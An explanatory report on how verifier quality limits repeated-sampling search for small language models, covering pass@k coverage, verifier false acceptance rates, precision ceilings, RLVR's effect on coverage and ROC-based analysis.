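# Verifier quality as the limit on test-time search for small language models

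## Small models, repeated attempts and the checks that choose between them

A language model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts will usually get it wrong on a single attempt. If it makes a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87 per cent. On average, though, only two of the hundred solutions will be correct, and a person or program still has to pick one of them out.

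In test-time search, a system uses extra computation when answering a question to produce many full or partial solutions, then keeps one. The broader terms "test-time scaling" and "inference scaling" also cover a single model reasoning at greater length. The verifier is whatever accepts, rejects or scores the candidate solutions. It can be a program that checks mathematical proofs, a set of software tests, a count of votes, a second trained model, or the original model evaluating its own output. Test-time search matters most for small language models, which take little compute to run again and are often wrong the first time.

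### Ways of making many attempts

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random, a process called sampling. The temperature, $T$, is a setting that divides the scores before the conversion, so a token with score $s$ gets a probability proportional to $e^{s/T}$. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and high temperatures spread it more evenly (*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, 2025). At temperatures near zero, a hundred attempts are nearly identical, so *CarBoN* (2025) recommends raising the temperature as the number of samples grows.

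The simplest way to use the samples is best-of-N, which draws N candidates and submits the one the verifier prefers. The verifier can choose in two ways, which Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) distinguish in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. A ranker compares the candidates and returns the best one, even if it is bad. An accept-or-reject check judges each candidate separately against some standard of correctness, so a system can keep sampling until one passes.

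Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no separate verifier. The system extracts the final answer from each candidate and submits the most common one. This works when answers are short and comparable, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Counting identical texts is useless for computer programs, because two correct programs may have almost no lines in common.

Tree search applies the verifier before a solution is finished. Beam search keeps a few partial solutions, extends each by a step, scores the results and discards all but the best. Monte Carlo tree search focuses on branches whose continuations have turned out well so far, but still explores some it has hardly tried. Both methods need a verifier that scores partial solutions reliably, which is harder than judging finished ones.

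In revision after feedback, the model writes a solution, receives an error message, a failed test or a critique, and writes another. The attempts are therefore not independent and cannot run in parallel. The source of the feedback matters a great deal. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, a critical review of the scaling literature, warns against treating a response from a running program, a human's correction, an answer key and the model's own critique as the same kind of feedback. A compiler error gives the model new information, whereas a longer critique by the same model may add none.

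### Generation and selection

Every method that returns one of its own candidates has to succeed twice. It must generate a correct candidate, and it must then select it. Emadi writes this as a product. Let $C_N$ be the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct, and let $r_N$ be the probability that the system picks a correct one, given that there is one to pick. The probability that the submitted answer is correct is then

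$$A_N = C_N \times r_N .$$

The first factor is coverage, also known as pass@N, which is the score a perfect verifier would achieve. Emadi calls the second factor conditional selection accuracy. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses "precision" for the ability to identify correct samples. This is easy to confuse with the more common meaning of precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

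In the opening case, $C_{100}$ is 0.87. If the selector finds a correct solution half the time when one is present, the system answers correctly about 43 per cent of the time. If the selector picks at random, the success rate is 2 per cent, the same as for a single attempt.

Because the success rate is the product of coverage and selection accuracy, a better selector can be a better use of a fixed budget than more candidates. Emadi illustrates this with invented numbers. Each attempt uses one unit of a 12-unit budget and is correct with probability 0.2. One selector uses 0.1 units per candidate and picks correctly 65 per cent of the time when a correct candidate exists. A more accurate one uses 0.8 units per candidate and picks correctly 95 per cent of the time. The budget allows ten candidates with the first selector, for a coverage of 0.893 and a success rate of 0.580. It allows only six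 with the second, which lowers coverage to 0.738 but raises the success rate to 0.701. The example assumes that selection accuracy stays constant as candidates are added, which may not hold for real selectors.

Multiplying coverage by selection accuracy gives the chance of solving a single problem, but multiplying their averages across a benchmark does not generally give the share of problems solved. Suppose half the problems have coverage and selection accuracy of 1, while the other half have coverage of 0.5 and selection accuracy of 0.2. The system solves 55 per cent of the problems. Multiplying average coverage (0.75) by average selection accuracy (0.6) gives only 45 per cent, because the selector is more accurate on the problems with higher coverage.

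Coverage measures whether a correct candidate appears among the samples, and computing it requires an answer key, which a system in use does not have. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) formally separates producing a useful candidate from recognising it. Repeated sampling makes such a candidate increasingly likely to appear but does not guarantee that the system can recognise it. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) study programs checked by tests and identify two ways selection can fail. Sometimes the tests give right and wrong programs the same result, and better tests are needed to tell them apart. At other times the tests provide enough evidence, but the rule for combining it chooses badly, for instance by giving unreliable tests the same weight as sound ones, and the rule needs to be improved.

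### What each kind of verifier inspects

A verifier's reliability depends largely on what it examines. There is reason to hope for good verifiers, because many tasks are easier to check than to solve. For example, finding the factors of a large number may take a very long search, but multiplying them to check the answer takes a moment. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, call this the asymmetry of verification and add that some tasks are harder to check than to solve.

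Proof checkers are among the strongest verifiers. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step and accepts the proof only if each step follows by the rules of the logic. Stroebl and colleagues class such a checker as an oracle, meaning a verifier that never passes a wrong candidate. An oracle may still reject a correct candidate, for instance by running out of time, but this does less harm than accepting a wrong one, because the system can sample again after a rejection, while an acceptance ends the search. The guarantee covers only the formal statement as written, and the kernel cannot check whether that statement expresses what its author meant.

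Unit tests, the usual check on computer programs, run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They check behaviour only at those inputs, so a program with a bug that no test triggers will pass. A correct program can also fail if a test accepts only one output where the problem allows several. Brown and colleagues place software in a middle position because executing code gives far firmer evidence than reading prose, but a test suite treats the program as a black box and is less comprehensive than a proof checker.

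Majority voting picks the most common final answer without checking the reasoning behind it. This relies on correct attempts agreeing while wrong ones scatter over many different answers. If a model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, the vote returns that wrong answer. In the opening case, where two attempts in a hundred are correct, the correct answer wins outright only if no wrong answer occurs more than once.

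Reward models are trained to read a candidate and give it a numerical score, and they come in two forms. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole answer, and its training needs only a label for whether the final result was right. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, so it can be used inside a tree search and can, in principle, catch a solution that reaches the right number by a wrong route. Labels for single steps are expensive because a person has to read each step. V and colleagues describe a common substitute, in which a model continues from the step a fixed number of times and the step counts as sound if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer. The label then records whether the step can still lead to a correct answer, which is close to, but not the same as, whether the step is correct. Both forms of reward model check the text of the solution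 for features that accompanied correct answers in training, without executing or proving anything.

The last kind of check is self-verification, in which the small model checks whether its own answer is correct or criticises it line by line. It has the same text to inspect as a reward model, but it lacks a reward model's separate training, and it may still have the misunderstanding that caused the error.

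The ordering is rough. Three carelessly written unit tests can be a weaker check than a good reward model, and a vote may beat a poor reward model or lose to a strong one. But the ordering reflects one difference, between checks that run a fixed procedure on the candidate and checks that estimate from past examples what correct answers tend to look like.

### What counts as small, and why size matters

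The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the numerical weights it learns in training. There is no generally accepted threshold between small and large, as *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) notes. *Small Language Models* (2024), a survey of models for personal devices, sets the range for small models at 100 million to 5 billion parameters, while *Less Is More* (2026), on a mobile application, sets the limit at 3 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers one user quickly enough to be practical, which in 2025 included most models below 10 billion parameters. Here, "small" means below about 10 billion parameters, though some of the relevant experiments use larger models, of up to 32 billion.

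Memory is the hard constraint. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes, and those of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but may reduce quality. Google offers Gemma 4 in five sizes for such trade-offs. The Decoder reports that the smallest needs about 1.3 gigabytes once quantised and runs on phones with 6 gigabytes of memory.

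People use small models despite their lower ability for several reasons. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. A model on the user's own machine also works offline, and a hospital or bank can use it without sending records to someone else's server. *A Comprehensive Survey of Small Language Models* (2024) lists this privacy concern among the main obstacles to using large models. Search may recover some of the lost ability while keeping these advantages.

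It suits local hardware for a further reason, which Galanti and colleagues explain with a simple model. To produce one token, the processor must read all the model's weights from memory, and with a single user this reading takes longer than the arithmetic. If B attempts run in parallel, one reading serves them all. The time per step is roughly

$$\max\left(\frac{bP}{\beta},\ \frac{2BP}{F}\right),$$

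where $P$ is the number of parameters, $b$ the bytes per parameter, $\beta$ the speed of memory and $F$ the speed of arithmetic. Until B reaches $bF/2\beta$ the first term dominates and additional attempts cost almost no time. On Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor, that point lies near 295 attempts. The estimate leaves out the memory traffic of long texts and the wait for the slowest attempt, and Apple's laptop chips, with less arithmetic to spare for each byte they read, have less room for free attempts.

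These motives also restrict the choice of verifier. Someone who runs a small model to keep data local cannot send candidates to a large model elsewhere to be judged, and a reward model as big as the generator doubles the memory needed if both stay loaded. A proof checker or a test suite doesn't add a second set of weights.

### Two views of the limit

Stroebl and colleagues argue that the verifier sets the limit. If it sometimes accepts wrong candidates, further sampling gives both right and wrong candidates more chances to pass, without making the verifier any less likely to accept a given wrong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) expresses the success rate of an accept-or-reject system as the probability that it accepts at least one candidate multiplied by the share of accepted candidates that are correct. For a given problem, more attempts increase only the first of these. On this view,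 effort should go into better verifiers, and because few tasks have a perfect one, most searches will level off well below their coverage.

The rival view starts from the fact that a system that only chooses among its candidates can never do better than coverage, whatever its verifier. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) concludes that a stronger verifier can approach this ceiling but only generating new candidates can raise it, so the verifier's diagnosis should be used to write better solutions. Brown and colleagues observe that a model which gives every sequence of tokens some probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. In practice the budget is finite. If the model in the opening case had solved the problem once in 50,000 attempts, a hundred attempts would contain a solution about 0.2 per cent of the time, and even the best verifier would rarely have a correct solution to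 choose.

Both claims are mathematically correct, but they differ on which factor is usually smaller for real models on real tasks. Emadi names a third possibility, a check so expensive that broad search is not worthwhile, as when each candidate needs a laboratory experiment. A researcher with an answer key can measure both losses on the same set of candidates. The share of problems with no correct candidate is the loss from generation, and the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the submitted answers is the loss from selection.

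The generator and the verifier are not fully separate, because a weak generator makes verification harder. Suppose a check passes every correct solution and one in fifty wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, the check will pass fifty correct solutions and one wrong one from a hundred attempts. In the opening case, where only two of the hundred attempts are correct, it will pass both of those and about two wrong ones.

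## How often many attempts contain a correct answer

To measure coverage, researchers usually draw a large number n of attempts at each problem, mark them all against an answer key, and work out the coverage for every smaller number of attempts k, hence the name pass@k. The obvious method treats the share of correct attempts as the model's success probability p and computes $1-(1-p)^k$. That curve flattens as p rises, so an estimate of p that is slightly too low costs more than an equally large error upwards gains, and the result is too low on average. Brown and colleagues avoid this bias with a formula from earlier work on code generation. If m of the n attempts at a problem are correct, then

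$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and two are correct. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 56 contain only wrong attempts. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent, whereas the obvious method gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. Coverage on the benchmark is the average of pass@k over all problems.

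### Results with 10,000 attempts

Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's Gemma-2B solved 0.02 per cent with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems with short final answers, Pythia-160M's coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 0.27 to 57 per cent. With enough samples, the coverage of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct exceeded the single-attempt score of OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o on all four tasks they tested it on.

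With equal computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on MATH, on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K and on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of Lean theorems. On CodeContests, the larger model almost always did better for the same computation.

None of the eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved any of 140 CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. They would therefore score zero even with a perfect verifier. Parameter count does not explain the result, since Gemma-2B is a sixth the size of the largest Pythia. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained less code. Failing 10,000 times on a problem is still compatible with a success probability of up to about 3 in 10,000 per attempt, but that possibility hardly matters to anyone with a finite budget, and the remedy is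 a different generator.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the opposite problem on MATH. Its coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent between 100 and 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues tried to select the correct answers using a majority vote, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and a vote weighted by that model's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent. At 10,000 samples, the model had generated a correct answer to 126 of the 128 problems, but this method selected one for only 53, so selection lost 73 problems. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples. Voting did so because drawing more samples does not make a rare correct answer the most common one.

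### Why coverage climbs slowly

A model's average success rate is a poor guide to its coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems in 27 per cent of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, its coverage with ten attempts would be $1 - 0.73^{10}$, or 96 per cent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* uses the measured rate for each problem and gets a coverage of 61 per cent for the same number of attempts, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

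If the model had no chance on those 44 problems, it would have to solve the other 84 in roughly 41 per cent of attempts to keep the same average. Ten attempts would then solve nearly all of the 84, giving coverage of about 65 per cent, not far from the measured figure. Most of the extra attempts go to problems that the model would have solved anyway. Adding a second small model helps less than one might hope, because the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems are correlated at 0.80.

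Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve often describes the growth of coverage $C_k$ with the number of attempts:

$$\log C_k \approx a k^{b},$$

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. The quantity $-\log C_k$ is zero at full coverage and, when coverage is high, roughly equals the share of problems still unsolved. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor. A curve through the two Llama figures on MATH, 82.9 per cent at 100 attempts and 98.44 at 10,000, has b at about −0.54, so the factor is about 3.5.

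This is slower than the decline for a single problem, where the chance of failing k times in a row is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential fall on individual MATH problems with the Pythia models and explained why the average behaves differently. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with a success probability below about 1/k. How quickly that group shrinks depends on how many problems have a success probability close to zero. If the share of problems with a success probability below p is proportional to $p^{\beta}$ for small p, the share still unsolved after k attempts is proportional to $k^{-\beta}$, which is the fitted curve with $b = -\beta$. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this for large k. They also prove, under mild conditions, that the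 average follows a power law only if the very hard problems are distributed in this way.

The simplest case is a benchmark whose success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected share of unsolved problems is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

so 99 attempts leave 1 per cent unsolved and 999 leave 0.1 per cent. Without the pile-up the pattern disappears. In data on attempts to make models break their safety rules, attackers succeeded against Llama 3 8B on every prompt within the sampling budget, and the shortfall fell faster than any power law.

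The curve is a rough tool for planning. The curve through the two Llama figures, extended back to small budgets, gives 52 per cent coverage at ten attempts and 11 per cent at one, but the measured values are 61 and 27 per cent. Brown and colleagues also report a poor fit for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH. More seriously, the formula always approaches 100 per cent as attempts increase, but coverage can't reach 100 per cent if there are problems the model cannot solve at all. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* allows for this: its model of difficulty can include a share of tasks that no sample ever solves.

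### Lucky guesses

A benchmark like MATH counts an attempt as correct if the final answer matches the key, whatever the reasoning. With thousands of attempts and answers that are often small whole numbers, some attempts will match by luck. To test how many, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, listed the most common answers in MATH's training set and submitted the same list for every problem. A list of 1,000 answers contained the correct one for 73 per cent of the 128 problems that Brown and colleagues had used. Every Pythia model did worse than the list. Yona and colleagues then read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B had reached the correct answer, and found wrong reasoning in nine. One went from 10 = 4x to x = 5, which matched the key.

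So the rise of Pythia-160M to 57 per cent is no evidence of hidden mathematical ability. Stronger models clearly beat the list, though much of their coverage takes little compute to reach. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is far larger than the small models, reached 97 per cent with 1,000 samples and 91 per cent with ten samples followed by 990 answers from the list. A few samples plus the list also closed most of the gap for Gemma-7B.

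Brown and colleagues, however, found mostly sound reasoning when they hand-graded 105 GSM8K solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the keyed answer. The reasoning was sound in 96 and flawed in six, and the other three were for a problem whose answer key was wrong. Even on problems that the model solved in at most a tenth of its attempts, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, one was flawed, and the other three were for the problem with the wrong key.

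These findings are compatible because the models and problems differ. Llama-3-8B-Instruct can do school arithmetic but sometimes slips, so its rare correct answers on GSM8K usually come from correct work. Pythia-12B mostly cannot do the mathematics in MATH, so its correct answers are largely accidental. The MATH problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves only a few times in 10,000 attempts fall between these cases, and Brown and colleagues graded none of those solutions. If some are guesses, a verifier that checks the reasoning should reject them, and not all of the 73 problems lost in selection are recoverable.

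Luck is much less of a concern with programs, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Gemma-2B's 7.1 per cent on CodeContests is therefore better evidence of ability than Pythia-160M's 57 per cent on MATH, even though Brown and colleagues found faults in the tests.

### Whether reinforcement learning narrows coverage

Many recent small reasoning models are accurate because they were trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program checks the final answers against a key or runs unit tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. This raises single-attempt accuracy, but coverage at large k may fall.

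*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), including Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With few attempts per question, the trained models were more likely to produce at least one correct answer, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, to restore the variety of its output, recovered only part of the loss. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports the same crossover in two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with up to 256 attempts.

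Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not teach it new ones. Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the measured decline but dispute that conclusion. Training commonly uses eight attempts per problem. One success in eight suggests a success probability of about 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of $1-(7/8)^{256}$, within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. Most updates are on problems like this, where more training can hardly raise coverage at 256 attempts but still concentrates the model on a few solutions.

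Their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B support this. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, single-attempt accuracy averaged over two benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number became unsolvable, so the usual decline in coverage is a net figure. When Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, coverage at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

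Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that lucky guesses inflate the base model's score. They count an attempt only if its answer is correct and an 8-billion-parameter judge model also finds its reasoning correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva.

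Guessing probably explains only part of the base models' lead at large k. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to AIME problems with success rates below 5 per cent. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model did for four of six. They also saw coverage narrow in programming, where guessing is much harder, but Wen and colleagues cite a model whose lead over its base persisted on a programming benchmark.

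A base model's wider coverage therefore helps only when the search makes hundreds of attempts and the verifier can pick out a rare correct solution. With only a few attempts, or a weak verifier, the trained model is the better choice because a higher share of its candidates are correct.

Distillation, in which a small model trains on worked solutions written by a stronger one, avoids this trade-off. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and its coverage stayed well above the base model's throughout. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes this to distillation supplying solutions from outside the model, whereas ordinary RLVR can only reweight attempts the model already makes.

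## How a checker's errors cap what search can deliver

A calculation shows how good a verifier must be to pick out a rare correct solution. Suppose the model solves a given problem in a fraction p of its attempts. The verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability t, its true acceptance rate, and a wrong one with probability f, its false acceptance rate. The system draws up to N candidates and submits the first one that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

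One attempt produces a correct, accepted answer with probability $a = tp$, and an accepted answer of any kind with probability $s = a + f(1-p)$. The system succeeds on attempt k if the verifier rejects the previous k − 1 candidates and then accepts a correct one. Adding up these chances gives

$$S_N = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1-s)^{k-1}a = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The bracket is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and $a/s$ is the precision of what it accepts. Only the bracket depends on N, so the system's success rate approaches $a/s$, the precision ceiling, as N grows.

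*Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a recent preprint by Srinivasan Iyengar, proves that the same formula holds if the system draws all N candidates and picks at random among the accepted ones. The candidates come in random order, so the first accepted one is already a random choice. Anyone can check this algebra by hand, so the paper's preprint status matters more for its measurements.

In the opening case, the model solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts. The table shows the success rate for four false acceptance rates, assuming the verifier accepts every correct answer (t = 1).

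| False acceptance rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 18% | 84% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 18% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 12% | 17% | 17% |

With ten attempts, search using a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers succeeds almost as often as search using a perfect one. With a hundred attempts, its success rate is 23 percentage points lower. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that, in general, false acceptances can lower the success rate by at most $Nf(1-p)$. This bound is small when there are few attempts, but it stops being informative when there are many.

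Selection accuracy therefore falls as the number of attempts grows. At f = 0.01, it is 96 per cent with ten attempts and 74 per cent with a hundred. Emadi's budget example held selection accuracy constant, so it would overestimate how well searches with many attempts perform with this verifier.

A verifier that accepts wrong answers also ends the search sooner. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives an average of $1/s$ attempts before the first acceptance. In the opening case, that is 50 attempts with a perfect verifier, 34 at f = 0.01 and between eight and nine at f = 0.1. At f = 0.1, most searches stop early because the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

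### Why the same verifier hurts a small model more

The ceiling is easier to interpret as odds. Among accepted candidates, the odds of a correct one against a wrong one are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}.$$

The first fraction describes the model, and the second describes the verifier. With t = 1 and f = 0.01, the verifier multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 100. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time starts with odds of 7 to 3, and its ceiling is 99.6 per cent. At a solve rate of 20 per cent, the ceiling is 96 per cent. The model in the opening case starts at 1 to 49, so its odds rise only to about 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The verifier is equally good in all three cases, but in the last it has to reject 49 wrong answers for every correct one.

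For the weakest of these models to have a ceiling of 90 per cent, a verifier that accepts every correct answer can pass at most one in 441 wrong answers. The limit is one in 36 for the model with a solve rate of 20 per cent, and about one in four for the model with a solve rate of 70 per cent.

Stroebl and colleagues use the ceiling to say when a weak model cannot catch a strong one. If the strong model is right with probability q in a single attempt, and q exceeds the weak model's ceiling, no number of attempts by the weak model will match it. In terms of the error rates, the weak model can never catch up when

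$$\frac{f}{t} > \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

For p = 0.02 and q = 0.7, the right-hand side is about 0.0087, or one wrong answer accepted in 114. At f = 0.01, the small model's ceiling is 67 per cent, below the strong model's 70, so it stays behind even with a million attempts. At f = 0.001, it matches the strong model after 63 attempts. Whether search can replace the larger model here therefore depends on how the verifier handles perhaps one wrong answer in a hundred. Stroebl and colleagues found that several weaker models failed this condition on programming tasks, with ordinary unit tests as the verifier.

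On a benchmark, the condition applies to averages, so a small model that cannot match the large one overall can still beat it on individual problems where the small model is strong or the verifier is strict.

### What false rejections cost

A verifier that never passes a wrong answer has a ceiling of 100 per cent as long as it accepts some correct ones. Rejecting the others only increases the number of samples needed. If it rejects half of the correct answers, the opening case needs 200 attempts to reach the 87 per cent that a perfect verifier allows with 100. Stroebl and colleagues mention that a verifier could reject every correct solution to some problem, but they are unsure whether this happens in practice.

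If the verifier also passes wrong answers, false rejections reduce accuracy too, because the ceiling depends on the ratio of t to f. At f = 0.01, halving t or doubling f lowers the ceiling from 67 to 51 per cent. Accepting one more of every hundred wrong answers therefore does as much harm as rejecting 50 more of every hundred correct ones. For a model that is usually wrong, false acceptances are much more dangerous than false rejections.

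When a system has very few attempts, a checker that rejects correct answers can lower its success rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested a 32-billion-parameter programming agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software. With one attempt per fault, the agent fixed 32.5 per cent. When a language model judged each fix and the system submitted only those scored at 0.5 or above, the share fell to 25.1 per cent, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

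Summary measures of a verifier can hide the difference between the two errors. The analysis by Mukherjee and colleagues implies that the gain of unlimited sampling over a single attempt is

$$\frac{a}{s}-p = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{s}.$$

The difference $t-f$ is called Youden's index. If it is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often and search gains nothing. Verifiers with the same index can still have very different ceilings. Suppose one verifier accepts every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, while another accepts nine-tenths of the correct answers and no wrong ones. Both have an index of 0.9 and correctly classify 95 per cent of a balanced set of right and wrong answers. In the opening case, the ceiling is 17 per cent with the first verifier and 100 per cent with the second.

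### When problems differ

The formula assumes that attempts at a given problem are independent and that p, t and f stay the same. Revision after feedback breaks this assumption, but repeated answers don't necessarily do so. If a model keeps producing the same wrong answer and the verifier always accepts it, the attempts can still be independent and the formula still holds for that problem, but f is very high. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns, however, that its estimates leave out dependence between attempts, including near-duplicates, and may therefore be inaccurate when N is large.

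As with coverage, the formula applies to each problem separately, and using a benchmark's average rates can mislead, though here the result can be either too high or too low. Suppose a verifier passes a tenth of the wrong answers on one problem in ten and none on the others, so that its false acceptance rate averages 0.01. If p = 0.02 on every problem, the success rate after 100 attempts is 80 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if the errors were evenly spread. A verifier does less harm if its mistakes are concentrated on a few problems. Iyengar found roughly this pattern in the public tests of CodeContests, whose false acceptance rate was zero on most problems and high on a few.

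Differences in difficulty have the opposite effect and lower the ceiling. Suppose the 2 per cent solve rate is an average over a fifth of problems that the model solves in a tenth of its attempts and four-fifths that it never solves. With f = 0.01 on every problem, the ceiling is only 18 per cent, mostly because the model never generates a correct answer to the unsolvable problems. But the verifier also accepts a wrong answer to these problems within 100 attempts 63 per cent of the time, whereas a perfect verifier would leave them unanswered.

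A rejection is also evidence that the problem is hard, as Stroebl and colleagues show with a simple model of easy and hard tasks. They fit it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. In the fitted model, 58 per cent of tasks are easy, and the solve rate is 0.87 on easy tasks and 0.13 on hard ones. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

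On the first attempt, the system has a 56 per cent chance of accepting a correct program and an 11 per cent chance of accepting a wrong one. If the verifier rejects that attempt, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42 to 83 per cent. On the second attempt, the chance of accepting a correct program falls to 26 per cent and the chance of accepting a wrong one rises to 19 per cent. By the third attempt, the chances are 15 and 21 per cent, so an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even with unlimited computation. If all problems were equally hard, every attempt would have the same odds and there would be no such stopping point.

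The verifier's error rates can also change with question difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* examined language models as judges on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, with candidates from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Both acceptance rates were correlated with difficulty. With 64 candidates, taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points. The formula predicted a gain of 10.0 points when Iyengar used one pair of error rates for all questions, and 4.6 when he used separate rates for each question. The candidates came from a much larger model than those this report covers, but there is no obvious reason for the statistical problem to disappear at a different model size.

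### The curve behind the two error rates

Many verifiers give a score, which the user turns into a verdict by choosing a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers both t and f. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) shows how the values of t and f across all thresholds determine what search can gain.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a verifier's true acceptance rate on the vertical axis against its false acceptance rate on the horizontal axis, with a point for every score threshold. It runs from the lower left, where the strictest threshold accepts nothing, to the upper right, where the most lenient accepts everything. Random scores give the diagonal between these corners. A perfect verifier's curve runs straight up the left edge and then along the top. Each curve describes one verifier on one question with one generator, because the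 error rates depend on which right and wrong answers the generator tends to write.

Rejection sampling draws candidates until the checker accepts one at a chosen threshold, with no limit on attempts. It draws an average of $C = 1/s$ candidates, and its accuracy is the precision at that threshold, $a/s = Cpt$. Tightening the threshold raises $C$ and lowers $t$, so it improves accuracy only if $C$ rises by a larger factor than $t$ falls.

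On the graph, precision depends on the slope of the straight line from the lower-left corner to the chosen point, which is $t/f$. As the threshold tightens, the point slides down towards that corner. If the curve itself leaves the corner with slope m, accuracy approaches

$$\frac{mp}{mp + 1 - p}.$$

In the opening case, a ceiling of 90 per cent requires a slope of 441. The exception is a verifier that scores some correct answers above every wrong one. Its curve starts partway up the left edge, so a strict enough threshold gives perfect accuracy with a finite average amount of compute.

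Best-of-N has no threshold, and its accuracy depends on the whole curve. If $t(f)$ is the height of the curve at false acceptance rate f, then

$$A_N = 1-(1-p)N\int_0^1 \psi(f)^{N-1}\,df, \qquad \psi(f) = (1-p)(1-f)+p\,(1-t(f)).$$

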